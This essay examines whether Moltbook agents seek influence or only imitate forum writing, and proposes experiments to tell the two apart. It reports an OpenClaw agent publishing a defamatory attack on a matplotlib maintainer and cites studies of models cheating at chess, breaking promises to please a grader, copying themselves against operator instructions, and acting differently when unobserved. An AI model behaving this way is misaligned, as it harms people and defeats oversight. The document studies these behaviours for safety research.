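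The small number of supernodes is not very informative. When a few agents get far more attention than the rest, the largest drop in attention is nearly always near the top of the list, so the method will find only a few supernodes on almost any day. The changes in which agents are supernodes are more informative, but the daily network grew from 19 agents to more than 23,000 within a week, and the site went offline partway through. The leaders of a new human forum might change just as quickly under those conditions, and the study has no human comparison.

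No agent dominated over the whole period either. Eudaemon_0 received the most comments, 4,462, but that was only about 0.25% of the network's interactions and 1.6 times as many as the tenth-place agent received. The top ten also included EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, two of the accounts that flooded the site with scripted comments, so some of the most prominent agents had become prominent by posting in volume.

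#### Asking agents who mattered

Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts.

| Result | Posts |
|---|---|
| Published | 45 |
| Received any comment | 15 |
| Received a comment that referred to a user or post | 5 |
| Received valid recommendations | 1 |

Even the valid recommendations disagreed with each other. Many of the other references were to users or posts that didn't exist.

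The 30 unanswered posts are weak evidence of anything, because the share that did receive a comment (33%) is almost the same as the share for all posts in Feng and colleagues' data (34%). The invented references are better evidence, and suggest that agents answered the question by naming somebody, as a forum user would, without having anybody in mind.

An agent can stay influential only if its followers remember it. Most Moltbook agents saw a new selection of posts on each visit and kept few notes, so even a skilful and determined agent might have had to win them over again every day. The lack of lasting leaders is therefore better evidence about the audience than about the aims of would-be leaders.

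### The man who plays a barbarian warlord

Alexander conducted his survey partly to answer the more general question of whether it matters that an agent is only pretending to be a revolutionary. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord by asking himself at every moment what a real barbarian would do. The man plays the part so well that he recruits a horde, robs the bank, defeats the police, overthrows the mayor and rules the city. Alexander asks whether there is any fact about whether this man is role-playing a warlord or has become one.

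The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. We may never learn whether an agent is conscious or truly cares about anything, but the answer makes no difference to events in the world.
2. We can instead ask whether what an agent says has real causes and real effects.
3. Many claims about feelings and wishes can be tested this way.
4. A performance that is faithful enough has the same effects as the real thing.

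Alexander illustrates the third step with an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent does have that job and complains more when the project has more bugs. It has a real effect if the agent avoids cryptocurrency and sets up an online shop when it is later told to make money and given a choice of how. If both conditions hold, the agent is "annoyed" in a useful sense, whether or not it feels anything.

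We can test religions in a similar way. Suppose an agent religion forbids using software tools on the Sabbath. The religion has real effects if operators find their projects held up one day a week, but not if its followers post about the rule and keep using their tools.

The last step draws on the simulator theory of language models. If a chatbot is only pretending to be an assistant that knows about pasta, the user still gets a recipe that works. Likewise, an agent that pretends to write a program has actually written one if the program runs.

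Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" by these standards. The would-be barbarian wasn't a warlord because he couldn't gather a horde. But a more capable agent giving the same performance could meet the standards, so Alexander didn't conclude that the agents were harmless by nature.

#### What happens when the fair closes?

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "faithful enough", because two agents can have identical effects now and behave very differently later. Their later behavior also matters to anyone who has to live with them.

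Suppose two agents each spend a week recruiting for a coalition. One is playing a revolutionary because its feed is full of manifestos, and the other is trying to gain followers. If the feed then fills up with recipes, the role-player will probably start posting recipes. The follower-seeker may do so too, but only if recipes bring in followers. If the whole audience moves to a different site, the follower-seeker has a reason to move with it, while the role-player has none unless its role calls for that. And when the coalition needs something done that revolutionaries in books rarely do, such as paying a bill, the role-player has no familiar example to imitate.

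The warlord example excludes such differences, because the man never stops asking what a barbarian would do. Most performers stop when the fair closes or somebody gets hurt. A performer who would never stop is already very close to being a warlord, and Alexander's example is persuasive largely because it describes that kind of performer.

His own test can accommodate the objection, because he already asks how an agent behaves outside the original scene when he asks what it will choose the next day, in a different job. The test of causes and effects would distinguish the two recruiters if it were applied to enough different situations, but not if it were applied only to the damage done so far.

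### An attack on a software maintainer

A case from outside Moltbook shows that a familiar kind of internet post can have real effects. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), the change was obviously AI-generated and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

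Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts on his blog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task to give beginners practice. The agent researched him and replied with a 1,100-word attack on his character that included invented facts.

Angry posts about unfair maintainers are an established genre, and this one persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. But the post didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

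#### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific programs, schedule its own work, and blog often about what it was doing. The agent switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack.

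By the operator's account, their messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it to act more professionally but left it running.

They also published its persona file, which The Shamblog reproduces. It begins, "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, "call things out", support free speech and not "stand down" when it is right. It also says "Don't be an asshole." The file doesn't mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was.

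The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file. OpenClaw's default version of the file contains an invitation for the agent to edit it, and this agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent may therefore have picked up a combative attitude there, written it into its own instructions and later acted on it. If so, something from Moltbook had a real effect elsewhere, but nobody can confirm this without earlier versions of the file.

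#### Whose attack was it?

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without being told to attack, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He supports the 5% figure with activity records in The Shamblog, which show that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Few humans could keep that up, but an operator could have sent one message during those first eight hours. The operator's version of events is impossible to verify, and they had good reason to play down their part.

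If we accept the account, the attack came from both instruction and imitation. The operator had asked for a blog and an assertive character, and human text supplied plenty of examples of what an assertive programmer writes after a rejection. The agent may also have been seeking influence, because shaming a maintainer might get the code accepted. Its later behaviour fits that explanation less well. It published an apology within the same 59 hours, made no further attacks and kept submitting code to other projects. An agent that had chosen the attack to apply pressure would have had reason to keep it up, or to try it on the next maintainer who refused. But the agent had also seen the attack fail and been reprimanded, so a calculating agent might have stopped too.

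The damage to Shambaugh was the same whatever the explanation, as Alexander's argument would suggest, but the explanation matters in practice to anyone running a similar agent. If the persona file was responsible, deleting "Don't stand down" should help. If any model tends to write a grievance post after reading a rejection addressed to it, the operator would do better to require approval before the agent publishes.

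### Will pretend plots become real ones?

Alexander expected Moltbook to become less fake as models improved. In early February 2026 he estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every five months, and wrote that a strike that fizzles out today might really happen in a few years. He also expected pretend plotting to become real plotting once the agents were competent enough.

Models have improved quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to measure it against. By May, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

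In November, METR released an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially and that time horizons on the original chart had doubled every four months. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, the horizon would grow in a year to about 25 hours at Alexander's rate or 39 hours at the faster one. These are projections, but either horizon would allow agents to do much more than write a manifesto.

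The progress is real, not an artifact of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are barely easier for AIs than tasks taking 30, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was a smaller achievement than it sounds. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks get steadily harder, and all the growth since Claude Opus 4.5 has been in that range.

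#### Is a campaign like a programming task?

It is less clear that agents able to complete longer software tasks can also run longer campaigns. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's original tasks and real work, most of which METR had acknowledged. The tasks involved no other agents, a computer could score the results, and mistakes rarely had serious consequences. A campaign consists almost entirely of dealing with others, and one embarrassing post can ruin it.

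In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a related argument using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work at these companies than the charts suggest. The length of task that models could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

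The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a movement probably needs similar judgement. But attention is much easier to measure than the quality of a philosophical argument, because votes and followers arrive within hours. El and Zou had already trained small models on simulated audience approval, so a developer who wanted a good campaigner wouldn't have to wait for models' general judgement to improve.

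#### Ability is only half of the forecast

Alexander's forecast also assumes that the agents didn't follow through because they lacked the ability. If an agent dropped its republic because it had only ever been writing a founding document, a more capable model may write a better constitution and still abandon the project. Being able to work on longer tasks helps an agent achieve a goal it already has, but doesn't give it a new one.

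Astral Codex Ten also suggests that safety training might stop the agents. As a pretend plot becomes effective, they might say that the game was fun but they don't want to rob the bank. Alternatively, a forum full of lobster-themed AIs may be so unlike the conversations in their training that the training stops working. Shambaugh's case is weak evidence that the training can fail this way, since he expected ChatGPT or Claude to refuse a direct request for such an attack. But it is one incident with an unidentified model, and nobody has shown that the model would have refused a direct request.

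A model doesn't need ambitions of its own to run a real campaign, because an instruction in its persona file can make it persist. MJ Rathbun, whose file included "Don't stand down," wrote one attack and then an apology. A more capable model with the same instruction might answer every critic, write to the maintainer's colleagues and keep going for weeks, even if its operator had only wanted some bugs fixed.

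## Which experiments could tell imitation from influence-seeking?

Instruction, imitation and influence-seeking can each explain MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer, and more incidents of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. Researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s had a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells that history as a warning to people who study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want.

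The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", seemingly inventing a phrase. But her trainers recorded the most impressive moments without working out how often a chimp would produce one by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim for the right signs. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim only begged for an orange over and over.

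Moltbook's agents obviously produce language, but it is unclear whether they want anything. With Nim, the chimpanzee, the doubt was whether he was using language to ask for an orange, since nobody doubted that he wanted it.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies have no control condition, and researchers use words like "pretending" that imply intention. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

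The coronation posts are weak evidence of influence-seeking, much like the ape-language anecdote about a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. People shared the posts because they stood out among tens of thousands of others, and operators may have prompted agents to write them. Summerfield and colleagues propose repeating alarming experiments with a harmless cover story as a control. On Moltbook, we could give agents the same vague order to get noticed and test whether they recruit for a gardening club as readily as for a coalition of machines.

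### Six tests

Persona files are hidden on the real site, but a researcher who runs agents on a private copy writes all their persona files and can leave out any mention of influence.

The table shows what four explanations predict for self-promoting agents. "Order" means a specific instruction, such as to advertise a certain token. An agent ordered to gain followers would behave like one whose character wants followers, for as long as the order is in effect.

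| Test | Order | Imitation without a goal | Goal of the played character | Goal of the model in any character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the site's genre but keep its rewards | Promotes as before | Takes on the habits of the new genre | Seeks influence if the character survives the change | Seeks influence by whatever works in the new genre |
| Reward modesty or silence | Promotes as before | Keeps boasting | Becomes modest if the character would | Becomes modest |
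| Give votes at random | No change | Changes only if votes alter the page it reads | Repeats what got votes | Repeats what got votes |
| Remove the readers | Promotes as before | Keeps boasting if the page looks the same | Mostly stops | Stops |
| Block the usual route | Stops or reports a problem | Writes whatever suits the remaining options | Tries other routes that fit the character | Tries any route that works |
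| Swap the persona | Promotes under every persona | Varies with persona and page | Seeks influence only as an ambitious character | Seeks influence even as a shy one |

#### Change the genre

Researchers could rebuild the forum as a shared laboratory notebook with the same points and ranking. An imitating agent should then start to write like a lab worker, while one that seeks influence should look for whatever earns points there.

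The readers are language models too, so the notebook may also change what they reward. Boasts might disappear because they stopped earning points. The researchers would have to award the points themselves, by the same rule in both settings.

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, ran a test of this kind with investigation games instead of social media. The three games had the same four stages and types of action (reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around). Only the story differed between games, with one about a disease outbreak, one about a computer fault and one about a diamond theft. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B played 1,890 sessions under ten personas.

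The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran most tests in the crime game. These habits often didn't help. Reading went with success in the computer game, but in each of the other two games, two of the three models did worse when they relied more on the favoured action. (A player that is already stuck may talk more, so the talking didn't necessarily cause the failures.)

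So a genre can control what an agent does even when its task stays the same, as the imitation explanation requires. The study also suggests how to recognise when an agent is following an order. Personas stayed recognisable across games mainly when their descriptions pointed to a particular action, such as a preference for learning through conversation. When Wang and colleagues removed such words from one persona but kept its psychology, its consistency fell by 95%. An agent told to "ask for upvotes" in its persona file would probably behave much more consistently across genres than one told "you are ambitious".

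#### Reward modesty or silence

Researchers could instead give influence to agents that answer beginners' questions, or to those that post least. The second test would reveal more, because few people on human forums seek influence by posting less, so agents would have little such behavior to imitate.

Post-training makes the modest version hard to interpret, because an agent that starts answering beginners patiently may just be acting as the helpful assistant it is by default. The evidence of influence-seeking would be stronger if the researchers changed the rewards several times and the agent switched between modesty and boasting to match whichever was rewarded. For the silent version, the researchers would have to remove the lines in Moltbook's instructions that encourage agents to take part.

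Sakib and colleagues came close to running this test when they raised the cost of extreme memes in their meme market. The agents didn't adapt.

#### Give votes at random

Votes on the real site are correlated with other factors. In *Form Without Function*, the best predictor of whether a post got any engagement was its author's karma, followed by follower count and post length. Posts of more than 500 words got engagement 84.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% for those of ten words or fewer. If an agent writes more long posts after a success, it may be responding to the votes, or it may have tended to write long posts all along.

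Randomly adding votes would separate imitation from influence-seeking. For every new post, researchers would flip a coin and add, say, 20 upvotes if it lands heads. Any difference between what agents write after heads and after tails must come from the votes. Li, Li and Zhou's study of net progress only approximates this by shuffling scores after the fact.

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* They put 558 agents running on the small model Qwen-8B into a simulation of the Chinese network Weibo. They varied how many posts an agent saw at once, from 7 to 33, and what the prompt described as typical behaviour. Agents responded to both, and their response to popular posts depended on the conditions. But the like counts came from the agents' own choices, so a popular post could simply have been a better one. The likes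 were also on other accounts' posts, so the study is more about whether agents follow the crowd than whether they try to gain followers.

Even if votes are assigned at random, imitation could still produce the result, because showing 20 upvotes beside a boast changes the page the agent reads. To control for this, researchers could show all agents the same votes but tell half of them that the numbers came from a display error. An agent that wants real influence should ignore the votes when told they are an error.

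#### Remove the readers

An agent that promotes itself to gain followers has no reason to do so on a site nobody will read. An agent that imitates forum users should keep promoting itself there as long as the page looks the same.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested how an audience affects what agents say in debates. Pairs of agents discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that the researchers described as confidential. In some runs, one agent had something to lose by disagreeing in public, such as a sponsor's support.

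The agents' public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time without this pressure and about 40% of the time with it across ten models, even though nobody had told the agents to please their partners. The rate under pressure ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues avoid treating the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs. Characters in fiction also confess in private what they couldn't say in public, so the result fits imitation as well as it fits a character protecting its career. A better test for self-promotion would leave the forum page unchanged and add only the information that the site has no readers.

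Telling an agent that nobody is reading may also suggest that nobody is checking. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) helps separate the effect of having an audience from that of being monitored. It divides 100 sessions among five conditions. In one, the instructions name university researchers as the audience but promise that no one is monitoring the session. In another, an automated AI auditor replaces the human observers. An experiment on boasting would need similar conditions.

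#### Block the usual route

Researchers could stop a self-promoting agent from posting but still let it comment, vote and edit its profile. If the agent wants followers, it should try to win them through its comments or by rewriting its profile. But most agents would probably comment more if they couldn't post, so researchers would have to put the same restriction on agents that don't promote themselves and compare how the two groups react.

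Agents can find other routes to a goal that comes from a prompt. The agents in Arghal and colleagues' mazes fetched a key when a door was locked. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 tried in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though such a move may just be a bad one. A test of self-promotion has the same weakness, since an odd comment may be a new way to gain followers or may just be odd.

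#### Swap the persona

One experiment would have a self-promoting model play a different character, such as a shy librarian. The model should stop trying to gain followers if the ambition was only part of the earlier character, but continue, perhaps less openly, if the ambition is the model's own.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) compared how strongly roles and payoffs influence agents' choices. In its game, an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose between an environmentally friendly action and a harmful one. The payoffs favoured the harmful outcome in 12 of the 53 scenarios. When agents had descriptions of their roles, they almost never reached that outcome, even if they also had a complete table of payoffs. With the table but no descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it in 65–90% of cases. Llama-8B behaved almost identically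 in every condition.

In these models, an assigned role could outweigh the points on offer. But the largest model had only about 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and points in a payoff table may influence a model less than followers do. The role descriptions also stated what each character wanted, so they are hard to distinguish from orders. A fair test of the librarian role would describe her manner and interests without saying whether she wants attention.

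Behaviour that persists under every persona still wouldn't prove that the model has influence as a goal. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports training a model on plain statements about what it is. After training on some of these statements, the model chose to reproduce itself in a successor against its operator's instruction, although no training example showed this. Only statements describing something that can exist in several copies at once had this effect. The evidence comes from multiple-choice scenarios and a single training run per setup, but it suggests that a model could recruit followers because it has learned that it is part of a movement, without having learned to value influence.

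### How far should each result move us?

Bayes' rule shows why some observations matter much more than others. We multiply each explanation's starting probability by how likely our observation would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. All the numbers below are invented, including the starting probabilities.

An agent writes a boastful post. An experimenter then stops boasts from earning votes, without changing how the page looks. The agent, which can check its scores, stops boasting.

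| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a boastful post | After the post | Chance of dropping boasts | After it drops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 40% | 50% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| Imitation without a goal | 40% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
| Goal of the character | 15% | 50% | 16% | 70% | 53% |
| Goal of the model | 5% | 50% | 5% | 80% | 20% |

The post raises the combined probability of the two goal explanations only from 20% to 22%, because a boast was about equally likely under every explanation. The probability then rises to 74% when the boasts stop, because stopping was about ten times as likely if the agent had a goal as if it didn't.

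A thousand boasts from the same agent wouldn't replace this experiment, because one line in a persona file could produce all of them. Under Bayes' rule, each post counts as new evidence only if the posts are independent.

If the agent had gone on boasting, the probability of the two goal explanations would have fallen to about 8%. But this assumes the agent knew that boasting no longer raised its scores. If it never saw its scores, as may have been true of many agents on Moltbook, we learn almost nothing.

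We also learn little about whose goal it is if the agent drops the boasts, because the goal is still 2.6 times as likely to be the character's as the model's. We could then give the same model the librarian persona and see whether it still seeks followers. Suppose the chance that it does is 80% if the goal is the model's, 10% if it is the character's and 5% under either of the other two explanations. The probability that the goal is the model's then rises to 71% if the librarian seeks followers and falls to 5% if it doesn't.

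### Changing what a model has read

A more direct way to test imitation is to change the text that a model learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying the stories and discussion about AI. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion word fragments. For one version, they filtered out most text about AI, removing about 9% of the documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

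They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal against its developers' wishes. The table shows how often the models chose that action before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
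| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked far better than the filter, and their effect, unlike that of the bad examples, carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

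Models can learn a behavior from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues mention a model trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When researchers told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin's responses.

To apply this to Moltbook, researchers could remove posts by human influencers from one model's training text and stories of rebellious machines from another's. If agents running on the first model stopped asking for followers but still wrote manifestos, and those running on the second did the reverse, we would know which human texts each behaviour came from. Training these models would take a lot of computing, since Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processor time on advanced chips for each of their models. But they got much of the effect by adding documents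 only in the last 1% of pretraining, so adding stories at that stage about agents that ignore their follower counts would take less.

The experiment would show where the behaviour came from, but not what controls it now. A model trained without influencers' posts might boast less because it had nothing to imitate, or because it had never learned that boasting can win followers. Changing the rewards for boasting for both models would help to distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the model trained without the posts should start boasting once it learns that boasting is rewarded.

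Models this small also can't run a realistic agent, so Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice scenarios. They trained each version only once.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal state at each step of processing a text is a long list of numbers, called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure which kind of character a model is playing. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

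Lu and colleagues had each of three models play 275 roles, including influencer, prophet and narcissist, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, one end of this direction had roles like consultant and reviewer, and the other had bards, ghosts and tricksters. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end. They call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

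When researchers pushed a model's activations away from its assistant persona, the model more readily claimed to be someone else. A strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which sounds a lot like Moltbook's religions.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when they talked to distressed users or discussed their own nature as AIs. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in their position. Moltbook's feed was full of discussion about AI consciousness, so reading it could plausibly have moved agents away from the assistant.

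Lu and colleagues can also stop the drift. They set a minimum τ for a model's position on the axis and correct its activations h whenever they fall below it:

new h = h − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula moves the activations 2 units towards the assistant end of the axis. If the position is 6, nothing changes. When users tried to get harmful answers by assigning the models a harmful role, this correction cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on capability tests.

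Researchers could run the same correction on agents that read a Moltbook-like feed. If the manifestos and coronations stopped, they probably came from characters that the model had drifted into. If agents kept promoting themselves while staying close to the assistant character, drift would not explain it. Ronin's posts about productivity, for example, sound more like a consultant than like one of the stranger characters a model can drift into. Such self-promotion could come from a goal of the model, but it might also come from the assistant character, which can readily write marketing copy.

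Persona vectors, a related method from 2025, would allow a more specific measurement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method begins with a description of a trait. Researchers collect the model's activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other. They can use the resulting direction to monitor the trait, strengthen it or weaken it.

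Researchers with a vector for status-seeking could check whether it becomes active before an agent writes a boast, and also before the agent chooses to write something modest because modesty is rewarded. Activity before a boast would be weak evidence of influence-seeking on its own, because a model has to represent status-seeking even to write a novel about an influencer. Activity before a strategically modest post would be harder to explain as imitation of a genre.

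### Teaching a model what its audience wants

In most of the tests above, the researchers have to tell the agent about a change, which is a weakness because telling it also changes the text it reads. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues avoid this by training the information into the model. They wanted to know whether models do what their developers and users want or what the models believe a grader, the automatic process that scores answers in training, will reward.

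Researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader and OpenAI's leadership supposedly preferred. They gave one copy of a model documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty, and gave another copy documents with those preferences swapped. They then compared what the two copies did on the same task.

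The models need to learn that the two parties want different things, because in early trials, models that learned only what one party preferred often assumed that the others would agree. For example, a model that reads only that the grader likes a certain style of code may use that style to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

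| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so the trend is specific to the grader rather than a general increase in obedience. In a separate test, training that rewarded cheating raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences on gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points.

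Researchers could run a version of the experiment for self-promotion by teaching one copy of a model that Moltbook's readers reward boasts while operators prefer modesty. They would teach a second copy that readers reward modesty while operators prefer boasts. Both copies would visit the same forum with the same instructions. If the first boasted in 70% of its posts and the second in 25%, the 45-point gap would show that the model follows what it was taught about its audience's preferences, even when they conflict with its operator's. If the second copy boasted more often, that would mean the model follows its operator's preferences instead.

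Højmark and colleagues had their documents describe only what people reward, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy the behaviour. This precaution isn't quite enough on a forum. If readers reward boasts, the forum is likely to contain many of them, so a model with no goal could infer that a boast is the most typical post. The documents could prevent this inference by adding that hardly any agent has noticed what readers like. Then an imitator should write ordinary posts, while an influence-seeker should still boast.

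The result would not show whether the goal belongs to the model or to the persona it adopts, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several personas. They would also need to test newer models, since the evidence for the trend in o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave differently from one that doesn't. Højmark and colleagues give examples from trials in which they told models what the grader wanted. One model decided to do what users wanted because it expected the real graders to reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. They picked these examples for illustration, but in each one the model's reason for siding with users has little to do with the loyalty it appears to show.

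A forum experiment could fail in the same way if the agent suspects a safety test. An influence-seeking agent may hide its ambition, and an agent with no goals may start to play another familiar character, the well-behaved AI that passes its safety test. Both would write modest posts, so modesty would be nearly worthless as evidence of which kind of agent wrote them.

Putting the information in through training helps, but Højmark and colleagues worry that future models will recognise beliefs that researchers have planted in them. Searching a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough either. They cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

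Summerfield and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of attributing suspicion to models too readily. Some studies conclude that models know when they are being tested because they can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. But a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. To find out whether suspicion affects self-promotion, researchers could vary how artificial the forum looks and check whether agents boast more or less.

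### Asking the agents

Asking an agent why it promotes itself would be much easier. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes his own agent explaining why it called its posts a mixture of sincerity and imitation. It said that a post about the gap between sessions did "resonate", because the agent was debugging files for a video game mod and that instance of it would soon end. It thought its comment was more than pattern-matching, but couldn't rule out that its interest was "a very good simulation of interest".

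Parts of the answer are easy to check. Alexander knew whether his agent was debugging those files, and anyone could read the comment to see whether it mentioned them. The claim about resonance is harder to check, because a model that has read many people's reflections on their motives could write it whether or not it was true, much as Claude Opus 4 wrote about its secret paperclip goal.

Researchers' questions can also create the motives that agents report. Before each choice, agents in the meme market filled in a form that allowed only three priorities, so an agent with no priority still had to name one. In the tournament, the form also required agents to reason about their competitors' strategies, so their comments about rivals aren't evidence of rivalry.

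Self-reports are sometimes accurate, though. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on bad examples from a narrow domain. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports described themselves as misaligned, in line with their behaviour. Those trained on insecure code also behaved harmfully but didn't describe themselves as misaligned. Telling which self-descriptions were accurate required measuring the models' behaviour as well.

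Asking an agent to predict its behaviour is therefore more useful than asking it to explain its motives. Researchers could ask an agent what it would post if boasts stopped earning votes, then test the prediction by removing those votes in a new session without the earlier conversation. If agents of a certain kind usually predict their own behaviour correctly, their accounts of their motives deserve some weight. If an agent says it would stop boasting but continues, researchers should rely on its behaviour rather than on what it said.
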